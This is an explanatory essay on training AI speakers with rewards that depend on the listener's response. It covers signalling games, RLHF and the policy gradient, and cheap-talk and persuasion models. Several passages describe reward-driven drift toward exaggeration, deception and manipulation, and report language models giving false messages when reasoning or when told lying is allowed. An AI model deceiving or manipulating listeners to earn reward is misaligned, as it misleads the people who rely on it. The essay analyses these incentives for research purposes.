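# Rewarding a speaker for the listener's response: when training favours manipulating over informing

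## What it means to reward a speaker for the listener's response

Developers can train an AI system by rewarding it for what the receiver of its message then believes, does or approves of. The system is the speaker, and the receiver, which may be a person or another system, is the listener (game theorists write "sender" and "receiver"). A sales assistant might earn reward when the customer buys, a debating model when the judge sides with it, and a chatbot when the user clicks a thumbs-up. Each of these is a listener-success reward, which depends on whether the listener gives the response that the designers set as the speaker's goal.

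A speaker can earn such a reward with accurate messages, but also with flattery, exaggeration or invention if they produce the rewarded response. Which of these training favours depends on the set-up. In the oldest set-up in the literature, a speaker cannot do well without accuracy.

### The Lewis signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described it in *Convention* (1969). The speaker sees the state of the world but can do nothing except send a sign. The listener sees only the sign, and then acts. State and act together fix what both of them earn. Lewis's example was Paul Revere's lantern code: the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea, and Revere prepares the defences to match. Both men want the same outcome. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver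 Coordination*, give a slightly richer version with three states and three acts, where each player receives the number shown:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Act 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the three states are equally likely. If the speaker sends the same sign in every state, the listener can do no better than always choosing act 1 (or always act 3), and each player averages 5/3, or about 1.67. A code that separates state 3 from the other two raises the average to 3.33, and a full code, with one sign per state, raises it to 4.

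All of that gain comes from accurate information. The listener's act can depend only on the sign, so it can fit the state only if the sign varies with the state and the listener reads it correctly. A sexton who hung the wrong number of lanterns would send the defenders to the wrong place and lose along with them. Accuracy is not inevitable, though. Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out that a useless code, with one sign for every state, is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing alone.

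Lewis's players were rational and knew a good deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later showed that players need neither rationality nor this knowledge, since natural selection or simple trial and error can produce the same codes. This opened the game to machine learning. Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, describes the standard version. One neural network observes an object and emits a string of symbols. A second network reads the string and tries to pick the object out of a set that includes decoys. Both receive a reward if it picks correctly. The symbols mean nothing at the start, and they acquire meaning only because training reinforces the strings that lead to correct picks.

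In *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) define the speaker's reward as a function of what each player observed and what the listener did, but not of the message. Accuracy is rewarded in the Lewis game because the reward compares the listener's act with the state of the world. If the reward doesn't depend on the state, so that the speaker earns 1 whenever the listener performs act 1 and 0 otherwise, the speaker no longer has that reason to be accurate, and the best sign is whichever one produces act 1. A purchase or a five-star rating can be a reward of this kind.

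### Reinforcement learning with a listener in the loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by making its outputs more likely the more reward they earn. Rita and colleagues explain that RL needs only a score, whereas supervised learning needs a known target for every input. This makes RL useful when nobody can write down the right message in advance but anyone can see whether a message worked.

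The best-known form for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from human judgements or from a model that predicts them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use these to train a reward model, a second network that predicts what people would prefer. Finally, they have the language model generate responses, score each one with the reward model, and use the scores to train the language model.

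The reward model usually learns from pairs of responses that people have compared. It assigns each response a number, and the gap between the two numbers sets the predicted chance that a person prefers the first. In the common Bradley-Terry form, that chance is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), so a gap of zero predicts an even split and a gap of one predicts that 73% of people would choose the higher-scoring response. The scores therefore estimate preference, and they reflect accuracy to the extent that the people who compared the responses could recognise accuracy and cared about it.

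Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best, and warns that training can optimise it too far. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual remedy. Developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the one they started with, because a model that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty discourages change in general, whether or not the change makes the model more truthful. RLHF is now only one stage in training a large model. Another is RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program such as a proof checker scores the answer instead of a listener.

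A speaker can be rewarded for the listener's belief, action or approval. When the reward depends on belief, a judge reports how probable a claim now seems, and the speaker's reward rises with that probability. The action might be a purchase, a vote or a click. Approval is a verdict on the message itself, which is what people give when they compare responses for RLHF. These responses differ in how easily they can be checked against the truth. An experimenter who has the ground truth, meaning the correct answer in a form that can be used for scoring, can compare a reported belief with it directly. A purchase has no correct answer to compare it with unless somebody works out what the customer would have wanted. A rater giving approval can mark a message down for an error, but only if they notice it.

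### How the update treats true and false messages

The standard way to train on a reward is the policy gradient. A policy is the system's set of probabilities over possible messages, and the gradient is the direction in which to adjust the system's parameters so that the expected reward goes up. With x for what the speaker observes, m for the message, π(m | x) for the probability of sending it and R for the reward, the gradient is the average, over sampled messages, of

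R × ∇ log π(m | x).

The second factor is the adjustment that would make the message more likely, and the first sets how much of that adjustment to apply. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this is the same gradient as in ordinary training on text, except that each response is weighted by its reward. In effect, the model learns to imitate its own past outputs, and higher-reward outputs have a stronger influence.

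The expression has no term for truth, so a false message that earned a reward of 1 carries the same weight as a true message that earned 1. Accuracy can affect training only if the listener responds differently to true and false messages, which changes R, or if the designers add a term for accuracy to R. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes using the same training procedure with random rewards, which don't depend on whether a response is correct.

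In an invented example, a language model sells water filters and receives a reward of 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. It can tell customers truthfully that the filter removes most of the lead from tap water, which persuades 40% of them to buy, or exaggerate and say that it removes all the lead, which persuades 55%. At the start of training, the model exaggerates 10% of the time.

Let a single adjustable number, the log-odds of exaggerating, control the choice. Sampling an exaggerated pitch and reinforcing it pushes this number up by 0.9 per unit of reward, and reinforcing an honest pitch pushes it down by 0.1. (A rare choice moves the odds more when it pays.) The expected push is therefore

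0.1 × 0.55 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.0135,

which simplifies to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.15, the share of exaggerated pitches times the share of honest ones times the difference in success. The sign is positive, so the model drifts toward exaggeration, even though the honest pitch sells well and earns plenty of reinforcement of its own. It just earns less per attempt. With a step size of 1, the expected drift takes the model from 10% exaggeration to 50% in about 90 updates and to 90% in about 180. Nobody told it to exaggerate, and it needs no concept of exaggeration to get there.

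The same product appears in a more general result from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). The paper studies models' tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but its theorem covers any behaviour that a response either shows or does not show. Under light training, the frequency of the behaviour changes in proportion to the covariance between the behaviour and the reward. If the behaviour has starting frequency p, that covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between responses that show it and responses that do not.

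The effect of training depends heavily on how the model behaved beforehand. A speaker that never exaggerates gets no push toward exaggeration, because p is zero, and one that exaggerates in one pitch in a thousand gets a push of only about 0.00015 in the filter example. Under heavy training, comparing average rewards is no longer enough to predict the direction of the push. Shapira and colleagues show that the direction then depends on an exponentially weighted reward, in which rare responses with extremely high scores can outweigh a worse average.

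The size of the KL penalty determines how heavy the training is in this sense. A weaker penalty makes those rare high scores count more, so the penalty's size can affect the direction of the drift as well as the distance. In the simpler case of the filter seller, if we treat each pitch's success rate as its single fixed reward, the penalty changes only the distance. By Shapira and colleagues' formula for where training ends up, a penalty weight of 0.1 leaves the odds of exaggerating multiplied by e^(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5. The penalty keeps the model from heading for 100% exaggeration, but it still settles at 33%, over three times its original rate.

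Suppose a share c of customers look up the laboratory report and reject any exaggerated pitch, while the honest pitch sells as before. The exaggerated pitch now wins 0.55 × (1 − c) of the time, which equals the honest pitch's 0.40 when c = 1 − 0.40/0.55, or about 27%. Above that share, the gradient changes sign and the same training procedure teaches honesty, which also protects the customers who don't check. If 40% check, the exaggerated pitch wins only 33% of customers and the push becomes −0.0063. This assumes that the checkers are typical customers. If they are sceptics who would have rejected the exaggerated pitch anyway, their checking changes little.

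The designers could instead build accuracy into the reward themselves. A penalty averaging more than 0.15 per exaggerated pitch removes the advantage of exaggerating. If an automatic checker catches only half the exaggerations, the penalty for each one it catches has to exceed 0.30.

A gradient towards a behaviour creates an incentive for it, but training may not produce the behaviour. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. They list reasons a system may not follow an incentive: too little data, too little training, too little capacity, or a training run that gets stuck at another solution. Real speakers also choose among far more than two messages, and several traits of a message change at once. The algebra predicts the direction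 in which training pushes a speaker, but an experiment is needed to find out whether the speaker's behaviour changes and by how much.

### Informing, steering, deceiving, manipulating

Steering a listener means changing what the listener does, by any means. Informing is steering by making the listener's beliefs more accurate, and manipulation is steering by distorting or bypassing the listener's judgement. A listener-success reward is a reward for steering of either kind.

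None of these terms simply means saying something true or saying something false. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) gives the example of a car manufacturer that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a more credible organisation gave a competitor a different award. Every word of the advertisement may be true, but it still makes the customer's understanding of the two cars less accurate.

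Does a speaker have to intend any of this? In ordinary usage deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, and it is disputed whether language models have intentions, or beliefs for that matter. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoid the dispute by borrowing a definition from the study of animal signals. In their version a speaker deceives when three conditions hold:

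1. The listener registers something, Y, from the speaker, which can include the speaker's silence.
2. The listener responds in a way that benefits the speaker and that would be appropriate if Y meant X.
3. X is not the case.

The exaggerated pitch fits the definition. The customer hears that the filter removes all the lead and buys it, which raises the speaker's reward and would be sensible if the claim were true, but the claim is false. The definition does not depend on what goes on inside the model. Kenton and colleagues suggest interpreting "benefits the speaker" in terms of the training objective, as lower loss or higher reward. They use this clause to separate deception from error, since a false statement that gains the system nothing is just a mistake. They accept that white lies count as deception under the definition.

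Their definition of manipulation has the same structure. The listener perceives something from the system and responds in a way that benefits the system, because the listener's rational deliberation was bypassed, the listener adopted a faulty mental state, or the listener is under pressure and faces a penalty from the system for refusing. They concede that this may be too broad, since it covers a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs, and arguably a joke or a novel with a plot twist. They would rather notice such cases and let them pass than miss the harmful ones.

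A critic can object to the benefit clause. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, imagines a language model that has read many forum posts about a seahorse emoji. No such emoji exists, but the model represents its existence as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks whether the emoji exists, the model says yes and links to a forum. Thormann aims the example at other definitions that ignore the speaker's internal states, but the objection also applies to this one. If users reward confident, sourced answers, the false answer benefits the speaker, so the definition counts an honest mistake as deception. Thormann would reserve "strategic deception" for systems with internal states that work like beliefs and desires, where the system represents the claim as false and acts to make the listener accept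 it.

Tarsney wants the definition to depend even less on the speaker. Tarsney thinks that defining a system's benefit by its training objective is too narrow, and that inferring its goals from its behaviour brings back the problem the definition was supposed to avoid. Bypassing deliberation is also not always bad, since people sensibly accept the word of a trustworthy source without much thought. On Tarsney's account, a statement is deceptive if it tends to move listeners away from the beliefs they would endorse after seeing all the available relevant information and having adequate time to think. It is manipulative if it tends to move them away from the choices they would endorse under the same conditions. An advantage of this account is that it could be tested on people, though Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model properly would take thousands of hours of human work.

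Other accounts require intention. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes defining AI deception as an intentional act, which makes sense for a statute that has to assign fault. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues, however, that accounts based on intention fit worst when AI systems manipulate without anyone intending it, and that this unintended manipulation may be a greater threat than deliberate misuse.

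Kenton and colleagues made the more useful choice for studying training rewards. The policy gradient contains no term for intent, so it reinforces a mistake that happens to sell filters exactly as it would a lie. After enough rounds, the mistake persists because it was rewarded, not because of what the speaker happened to know. The critics are right that this choice loses something. Thormann argues that a system which represents what its listener believes can tailor falsehoods to that listener, and so is more dangerous than one that has learned a single rewarded habit. Evidence about what a speaker knew when it said something false is worth having as a separate finding.

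### Four questions for any case

The conflict of interest is the degree to which the speaker's reward and the listener's good favour different actions. In the Lewis game it is zero. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015), in *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, found that the degree of common interest strongly predicts how much information passes between the players. In the filter example the conflict is partial. Forty customers in a hundred would buy on an honest description, and the entire incentive to exaggerate comes from the further fifteen who would buy only on an exaggerated one.

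Listeners also differ in their power to check or adapt. Checking means comparing the message with independent evidence, as the customers with the laboratory report did. Adapting means changing how one reads the speaker after being misled, for instance by discounting every claim it makes. The two networks in a signalling game adapt to each other throughout training. A fixed reward model does not adapt, and neither does a language model that plays the customer with frozen parameters. Kenton and colleagues add that simulated humans have quirks that real people lack, so a speaker trained on them may not transfer well to a human audience.

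Rewards also differ in whether and how they depend on the ground truth. The truth may enter directly, as it does in the Lewis game, through a penalty for false claims, or only through the judgement of a listener who may not know better. Shapira and colleagues distinguish rewards that are supposed to track correctness from rewards that come from human preferences. If the first kind favours a bad behaviour, someone has specified the reward wrongly. In the second kind, the same bias reflects a statistical pattern in what the raters preferred, and the reward model may be working as designed.

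Which pitch training favours can depend on when the reward is measured. Suppose the filter company counts a sale only after a month, by which time 40% of the misled customers have returned the filter, against 5% of those who heard the honest pitch. Exaggeration now yields 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 and honesty 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, so training favours honesty even without a checker or a fine. But Carroll and colleagues observe that optimising over a long period also gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. A recommender system cannot addict a user in one step, for example, but it might over many. A later reward protects the listener only if the listener has found out the consequences by then. If the model that sold the filter also writes the follow-up messages, it may get just as much reward by talking customers out of returning the filter.

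## A helpful speaker that says false things: the signalling bandit simulations

Shared interests keep a speaker accurate in the Lewis game, but they do so less reliably when a message can convey only part of what the listener needs to know. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which a speaker that cares only about the listener's reward often does best by saying something false.

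### The game and the three speakers

The game is called a signalling bandit, after the "multi-armed bandit", a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a player chooses among options whose payoffs are unknown at first. The listener has to pick one of several coloured shapes, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2. Circles are worth 1, squares −1, and a third shape (here called a triangle) 0. So a green circle is worth 3, and a blue square −3.

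The speaker knows all these values, but the listener starts out treating every whole number from −2 to 2 as equally likely for each feature. The speaker may send one message stating a value for one feature, such as "circles are worth 1". With six features and five possible values, there are 30 messages, of which six are true. Unlike the symbols in an emergent code, these messages have fixed meanings before play begins, so a message can be false and still be useful.

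The listener believes whatever the speaker says and then chooses by a softmax rule, which makes better-looking options more likely without making them certain. If r(a) is what the listener now expects option a to be worth, the probability of choosing it is

e^(3r(a)) / Σ e^(3r(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer and the 3 sets how strongly the listener favours the better-looking ones. A feature that the speaker didn't mention counts as 0, the average of the five possible values.

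Sumers and colleagues compare three speakers, which differ only in the utility they assign to a message m:

- The Belief speaker's utility is log P(w | m), where w is the true set of values and P is the probability the listener gives it after hearing m.
- The Action speaker's utility is log π(a* | m), where a* is the best option on offer and π is the listener's probability of choosing it.
- The Combined speaker's utility is Σ π(a | m) R(a), the listener's expected reward, with R(a) the true worth of each option.

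The Belief speaker never says anything false, because a false message would make the listener assign the true values zero probability, giving the speaker a utility of minus infinity (the logarithm of zero). It has no preference among the six true messages, since each rules out the same share of the possibilities. The other two utilities contain no term for truth.

The speakers are also noisy. Each sends a message with probability proportional to e^(β × utility), where β is 3 for Belief and Action and 2 for Combined. Nobody trained these speakers, but the Combined speaker is the one that RL training would settle on if the reward were the listener's payoff, all 30 messages started out equally likely, and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.5.

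### One choice, worked through

Suppose the listener faces a red circle (worth 1), a red triangle (0) and a blue square (−3). If the speaker truthfully says circles are worth 1, the listener expects 1 from the circle and 0 from the others, and picks the circle with probability e³/(e³ + 2), about 91%. If the speaker falsely says circles are worth 2, the probability rises to e⁶/(e⁶ + 2), about 99.5%. The listener's expected reward rises from 0.77 to 0.99, mostly because the listener now almost never picks the blue square.

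Both the Action and the Combined speaker therefore slightly favour the false message. By their formulas, the Action speaker says "2" about 32% of the time and "1" about 24%. The Combined speaker says them 23% and 15% of the time, and is more likely to give warnings such as the true message "blue is worth −2". That warning doesn't help the listener choose between the two red shapes, but it steers them away from the worst option. In this choice, the Action speaker gets the red circle picked more often (73.7% against 62.7%), while the Combined speaker earns the listener slightly more (0.482 against 0.456).

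The false "2" gives the listener a false belief but leaves them better off. Kenton and colleagues would count this white lie as deception. On Tarsney's account, the message is deceptive but, in this choice, not manipulative, because it moves the listener towards the option they would pick with full information.

The false belief can harm the listener later if the listener keeps it. Suppose the next choice is between a blue circle (−1), a red triangle (0) and a green square (1), with no new message. A listener who believes that circles are worth 2 picks the circle, now the worst option, 99.5% of the time and loses 0.99 on average. A listener who heard the true value of circles picks it 91% of the time and loses 0.86 on average, so the truth does nearly as much harm here. A listener who had received no message at all would average 0. The harm comes mainly from having information only about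 circles.

The exaggeration does more damage when the listener combines it with other knowledge. Suppose a listener who has learned the true values of the colours elsewhere must choose between the blue circle and the red triangle. Given the true value for circles, the listener values the blue circle at −1 and picks it about 5% of the time. The false value raises that estimate to 0, the same as the triangle, so the listener picks the blue circle half the time.

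Exaggerating a good feature is a fairly mild fault in this game. Averaged over all 84 ways of drawing three options from the nine, a listener who knows only "circles are worth 2" earns 0.64, while one who knows only their true value earns 0.56, because the overstatement makes the listener follow good advice more consistently. Praising a bad feature that the best option happens to have is much worse. When the options are a green square (1), a red triangle (0) and a blue triangle (−2), the listener picks the green square 99.5% of the time after hearing either "green is worth 2" or "squares are worth 2". Neither the Action nor the Combined utility distinguishes the two messages. But a listener who then uses the first message in other choices averages 1.28, while one who uses the second averages −0.64, well below what they would earn by choosing at random.

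### The three simulations

The first simulation rebuilds a Lewis game inside the signalling bandit, with one valuable target and two worthless distractors. Each speaker has four messages, two true and two false. All three speakers behave identically, choosing between the two true messages and never sending a false one. Emergent-communication researchers usually study speakers in games like this, which is a reason for caution. A speaker that aims to give the listener accurate beliefs can look the same in such a game as one that aims to get the listener to act in a particular way, even if they would behave quite differently elsewhere.

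In the second simulation the speaker sees a choice of three options and considers only that choice. The third has the speaker consider a single choice among all nine options, and then tests its message on every choice of three. Sumers and colleagues also ran both with optimal speakers, which always send a message with the highest utility instead of choosing noisily. The results, averaged over the 84 choices, were:

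| Speaker | Considers | True messages | Best option chosen | Reward in the choice at hand | Reward across all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | – | 100% | 49.9% | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Action | 3 options | 33% | 77.2% | 1.18 | 0.486 |
| Combined | 3 options | 36% | 74.2% | 1.28 | 0.522 |
| Action, optimal | 3 options | 45.8% | 94.2% | 1.63 | 0.690 |
| Combined, optimal | 3 options | 48.8% | 94.2% | 1.67 | 0.710 |
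| Action | 9 options | 44% | 56.6% | – | 0.748 |
| Combined | 9 options | 53.4% | 62.7% | – | 0.949 |
| Action, optimal | 9 options | 50% | 62.4% | – | 0.958 |
| Combined, optimal | 9 options | 100% | 73.1% | – | 1.28 |

A speaker that picked messages at random would be truthful 20% of the time, and a listener who knew every value would average 1.75 when choosing among three options. The noisy Action and Combined speakers are therefore only somewhat more truthful than chance, but the listener earns more than twice as much in the current choice with them as with the Belief speaker. Across other choices, their messages earn the listener slightly less than the Belief speaker's randomly chosen true messages.

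Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the distortion of the listener's beliefs, which is part of the cause, but noise matters too. The optimal speakers that consider three options still say false things more than half the time, but their messages carry over to other choices better than the Belief speaker's do, at 0.690 and 0.710 against 0.539. The Belief speaker is a weak standard for honesty because it picks true statements at random, and two of the six ("red is worth 0" and "triangles are worth 0") give the listener no useful information. Its low score is due more to irrelevance than to truthfulness, since a speaker that always said "green is worth 2" would be just as honest and would earn the listener 1.28.

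Considering all nine options makes both of the other speakers more truthful. The best option is the green circle, and the Action speaker tries to get the listener to choose it. The false message "circles are worth 2" works as well for this as the true message "green is worth 2", so even the optimal Action speaker sends each half the time. The Combined speaker also counts what happens when the listener picks something else. The other green shapes are good, while the other circles include a blue one, so the optimal Combined speaker always sends "green is worth 2".

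That perfect score for truthfulness depends partly on the scale, because green's true value, 2, is also the largest number the speaker can say. If the speaker could say "green is worth 3", the listener's expected reward in the choice of nine would rise from 1.985 to 1.999 under the same softmax rule, and an optimal Combined speaker would send the false message. A wider range of choices gives the speaker good reason to mention features that matter and get their direction right, but much less reason to get the number right, at least with a listener who chooses a little noisily and has no other information to combine with the message.

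The simulations are calculations from formulas, and their listener takes every message literally and never learns that one was false. The speaker also sends only one message, so it cannot give the fuller description that might make exaggeration pointless. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge the literal listener and the single round as limits, and suggest that the listener could act in several situations after each message, so that the speaker has to plan for all of them.

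### People in the speaker's place

They also called for experiments with people, which the same group later ran. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) gave participants a version of the game in which truth and usefulness could conflict. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up in more detail. The participant is a tour guide, and a tourist who knows nothing about mushrooms must pick one of three. The mushrooms' colours and patterns have the same values as the colours and shapes in the original game, so a spotted mushroom corresponds to a circle.

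In the first experiment, participants chose freely among the 30 messages. A model that combined truthfulness and usefulness explained their choices better than either alone. The second experiment put the two aims in conflict. Participants saw one message and used a slider to show their preference between saying it and staying silent. They made a graded trade-off, and were more willing to say something false the more it would help the tourist.

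The model behind these results gives a message the utility

λ × (the listener's expected reward) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the message is true, −1 if it is false).

At λ = 0 only truth counts, and at λ = 1 the formula becomes the Combined speaker of the simulations. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a formal reconstruction of the model in code, lists the fitted weights, which show that participants' honesty depended heavily on what they understood their job to be. Participants with no special instruction had a λ of 0.55 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. Pushing them towards truthfulness lowered λ to 0.35 and 0.15, and pushing them towards usefulness raised it to 0.85 and 0.90.

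With a weight of 0.55 on usefulness, the speaker has little reason to exaggerate. In the choice worked through above, saying "2" instead of "1" adds 0.21 to the listener's expected reward, or 0.12 after weighting, but the penalty for the falsehood is 2 × 0.45 = 0.90. A false message can still score higher when it is far more useful than any true alternative. In the second experiment the only alternative was silence, which is one plausible reason for the higher weight on usefulness there.

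An earlier experiment by the group found the same reluctance to exaggerate. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) collected 2,772 messages from 99 participants advising tourists. Each message either told the tourist which mushroom to take or described the value of a feature. The tourist visited one, two or four mushroom patches, but the participant could see only the first. The model speaker gives the visible choice a weight of 1/H, where H is the number of patches, and gives the remaining weight to the average over unknown future choices. In one simulated case, this speaker points out a good spotted red mushroom when H is small, warns about blue ones as H grows, and eventually praises green ones, though the first patch has none.

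Participants also adapted to the longer visits. They mostly gave instructions when there was one patch and descriptions when there were more, and their messages became more useful for future choices. But where the model predicted exaggerated descriptions, such as "spotted is worth 2", they almost always gave the true value.

This is good evidence that people bring a norm of truthfulness to the task, but weak evidence about how they would respond to a reward for listener success, because they had no such reward. They were paid a flat $4 for completing the experiment and received no feedback on what the tourists chose. The attention checks also accepted only true values, which may have nudged participants towards honesty.

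The same data also cover a less trusting listener, which Sumers and colleagues built to infer what a reward-maximising speaker would have had to know to send a given message. When told that spots are worth 1, it still treats 2 as a real possibility. With instructions, this listener did much better across future choices than a literal one, by 0.42 on average, because an instruction reveals something about the speaker's values. With descriptions, it did slightly worse, by 0.07, because it allowed for inaccuracies that these speakers seldom introduced.

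### Language models in the speaker's place

Liu and colleagues gave the mushroom game to language models available around the start of 2024. The models had not been trained on the game, so the results reflect habits they already had. When free to choose its messages, GPT-4 said only true things, and 90% of its messages were helpful. A speaker in this game can evidently be honest and lose little helpfulness if it chooses the right truths to tell. The chat versions of two open models, which Liu and colleagues treat as the versions trained with RLHF, were more truthful than the base versions. Mixtral's share of true messages was 91% in the chat version and 63% in the base version, and Llama 2's was 59% and 41%.

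Asking the models to reason before answering often made them less honest. With reasoning, the share of true messages from the chat version of Mixtral fell from 91% to 57%, while the share of helpful messages rose from 72% to 83%. The false messages were also more often helpful, at 81% with reasoning and 48% without. Llama 2's and Mixtral's written reasoning focused on which mushroom the tourist should end up with.

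GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, was more truthful under the original instructions. When it reasoned first and could either say a given message or stay silent, 94% of the messages it chose to say were true. That share fell to 44% when Liu and colleagues told it that its job was to make sure tourists chose tasty mushrooms and that it was allowed to lie.

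## Agents that learn to signal when their interests differ

The tour guide in the mushroom game wants the tourist to do well, so even a false message is meant to help. A seller who earns a reward for every sale may not care how the buyer does. Economists have two standard models of how far a rational listener will go along with a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. The models give different answers because in one the speaker can commit in advance to a rule for what it discloses.

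### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses a speaker who knows something the listener does not. Economists call the speaker's messages cheap talk because sending them does not itself reduce the speaker's payoff and the listener cannot verify them. In the usual example, the state x is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener chooses a number y and loses (y − x)². The speaker loses (y − x − b)², so it always wants the listener to choose x + b, where b is the speaker's bias.

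Exact reports cannot last in this game. If the listener believed the speaker's number, the speaker would add b to it. A listener who expected that would subtract b, which would give the speaker a reason to add 2b, and so on.

A vaguer language can last because it leaves the speaker only large exaggerations. Suppose b is 0.1 and the speaker says "low" when x is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The listener answers with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. At x = 0.2, the speaker would like the listener to choose 0.3. The answer 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, so the speaker does best by truthfully saying "low". The speaker is indifferent only at the boundary, where it would like 0.4 and both answers are 0.25 away.

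Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium the speaker reveals only the interval that contains the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the maximum number of intervals, N, as the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1, where b is the speaker's bias. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, 0.05 up to three and 0.1 up to two. At 0.25 or above there is only one, so the listener learns nothing from the message. As in the Lewis game, a useless code is also an equilibrium, whatever the bias.

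### The prosecutor's rule

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) let the speaker commit in advance to how evidence is gathered and to reporting the result honestly, which a cheap-talk speaker cannot do. Their example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible, facing a judge who wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate (which forensic tests to order, which witnesses to call) before learning anything about the defendant, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result fully and honestly.

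The prosecutor's best investigation flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. A judge who sees a flag knows that the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, and convicts.

| What the investigation reveals | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 70 |
| Everything | 30 | 100 |
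| A flag on all the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | 60 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent. The prosecutor has not lied, and the judge knows both the rule and the motive behind it.

The investigation even makes the judge's beliefs more accurate, reducing the average squared error of the judge's estimate of guilt from 0.21 to 0.15. But the judge gets no more verdicts right than by acquitting everyone. The investigation establishes the innocence of only the 40 people it clears, whom the judge would have acquitted anyway, and leaves the other 60 equally likely to be guilty or innocent. So the prosecutor informs the judge, but only the prosecutor benefits. Tarsney's test is whether a message moves listeners away from the choice they would make with full information. The result here is mixed, because the flag moves the judge away from that choice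 for 30 innocent defendants and towards it for 30 guilty ones.

All of this depends on the prosecutor committing to a reporting rule before seeing the evidence. A prosecutor who could choose the report afterwards would flag everybody, so the flag would carry no information and the judge would acquit all 100. Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that, with commitment, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce communication. In Crawford and Sobel's model, which lacks commitment, the listener does better as preferences converge, provided the players settle on the most informative equilibrium.

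A speaker trained by RL is usually closer to the prosecutor who picks the report afterwards. Training reinforces a message that works on the listener today, even if it later ruins the speaker's credibility. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) make this point about the learning speaker in *The Algorithmic Advantage*. The listener cannot tell when the speaker is trying a different message, so it cannot respond to the experiment, and the speaker is limited to cheap talk.

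### Targets on a circle

The theory describes which languages could last, but learning agents might never find them. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, tested this with a game whose conflict of interest they could set to any level. The speaker's target is a random point on a circle. The listener's target lies b degrees further round. The speaker sees its own target and sends one symbol from a vocabulary of between 64 and 256 symbols, which have no meaning at first. The listener sees only the symbol and chooses an angle a. An agent with target T then suffers a loss equal to the shorter way round from a to T:

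L = min(|T − a|, 360° − |T − a|).

If the symbol carries no information, each agent's average loss is 90°, since the distance is equally likely to be anything from 0° to 180°. An average loss below 90° for either agent is therefore evidence that information has passed. The two losses add up to at least b, and to exactly b when the listener chooses a point on the short arc between the targets. The agents' interests are identical at b = 0° and directly opposed at b = 180°, where the losses always total 180° and one agent can reduce its loss only by increasing the other's.

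Noukhovitch and colleagues trained two small neural networks, each on its own loss, at seven values of b from 0° to 180°. For each value, they tried 100 combinations of training settings and reported the one with the lowest total loss, averaged over five runs. The results therefore show how well such agents can do under favourable settings, which may be better than they typically do.

Communication decreased steadily as b increased. Both agents beat the 90° baseline when the conflict was moderate, although earlier work had suggested that self-interested agents would not learn to use a cheap-talk channel without an extra incentive. At 120° communication became chaotic and negligible, and at 180° it disappeared after some early instability.

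A listener that knows its own target will go there, which leaves the speaker with a loss of b. For the speaker, this is better than sending noise when b is below 90° and worse when b is above 90°, which suggests why the limit lies roughly where it does.

### Languages that never settle

The agents in the circular game generally kept changing their policies instead of converging on a fixed code, but their losses stayed about the same. Calvano and colleagues explain how a language can keep changing and still be informative. Their speaker plays a version of the Crawford–Sobel game with a finite number of states, and learns by keeping a table of how well each message has worked in each state. It prefers the messages with the best record but sometimes picks one at random. The listener always knows the speaker's current habits and responds to them as well as possible.

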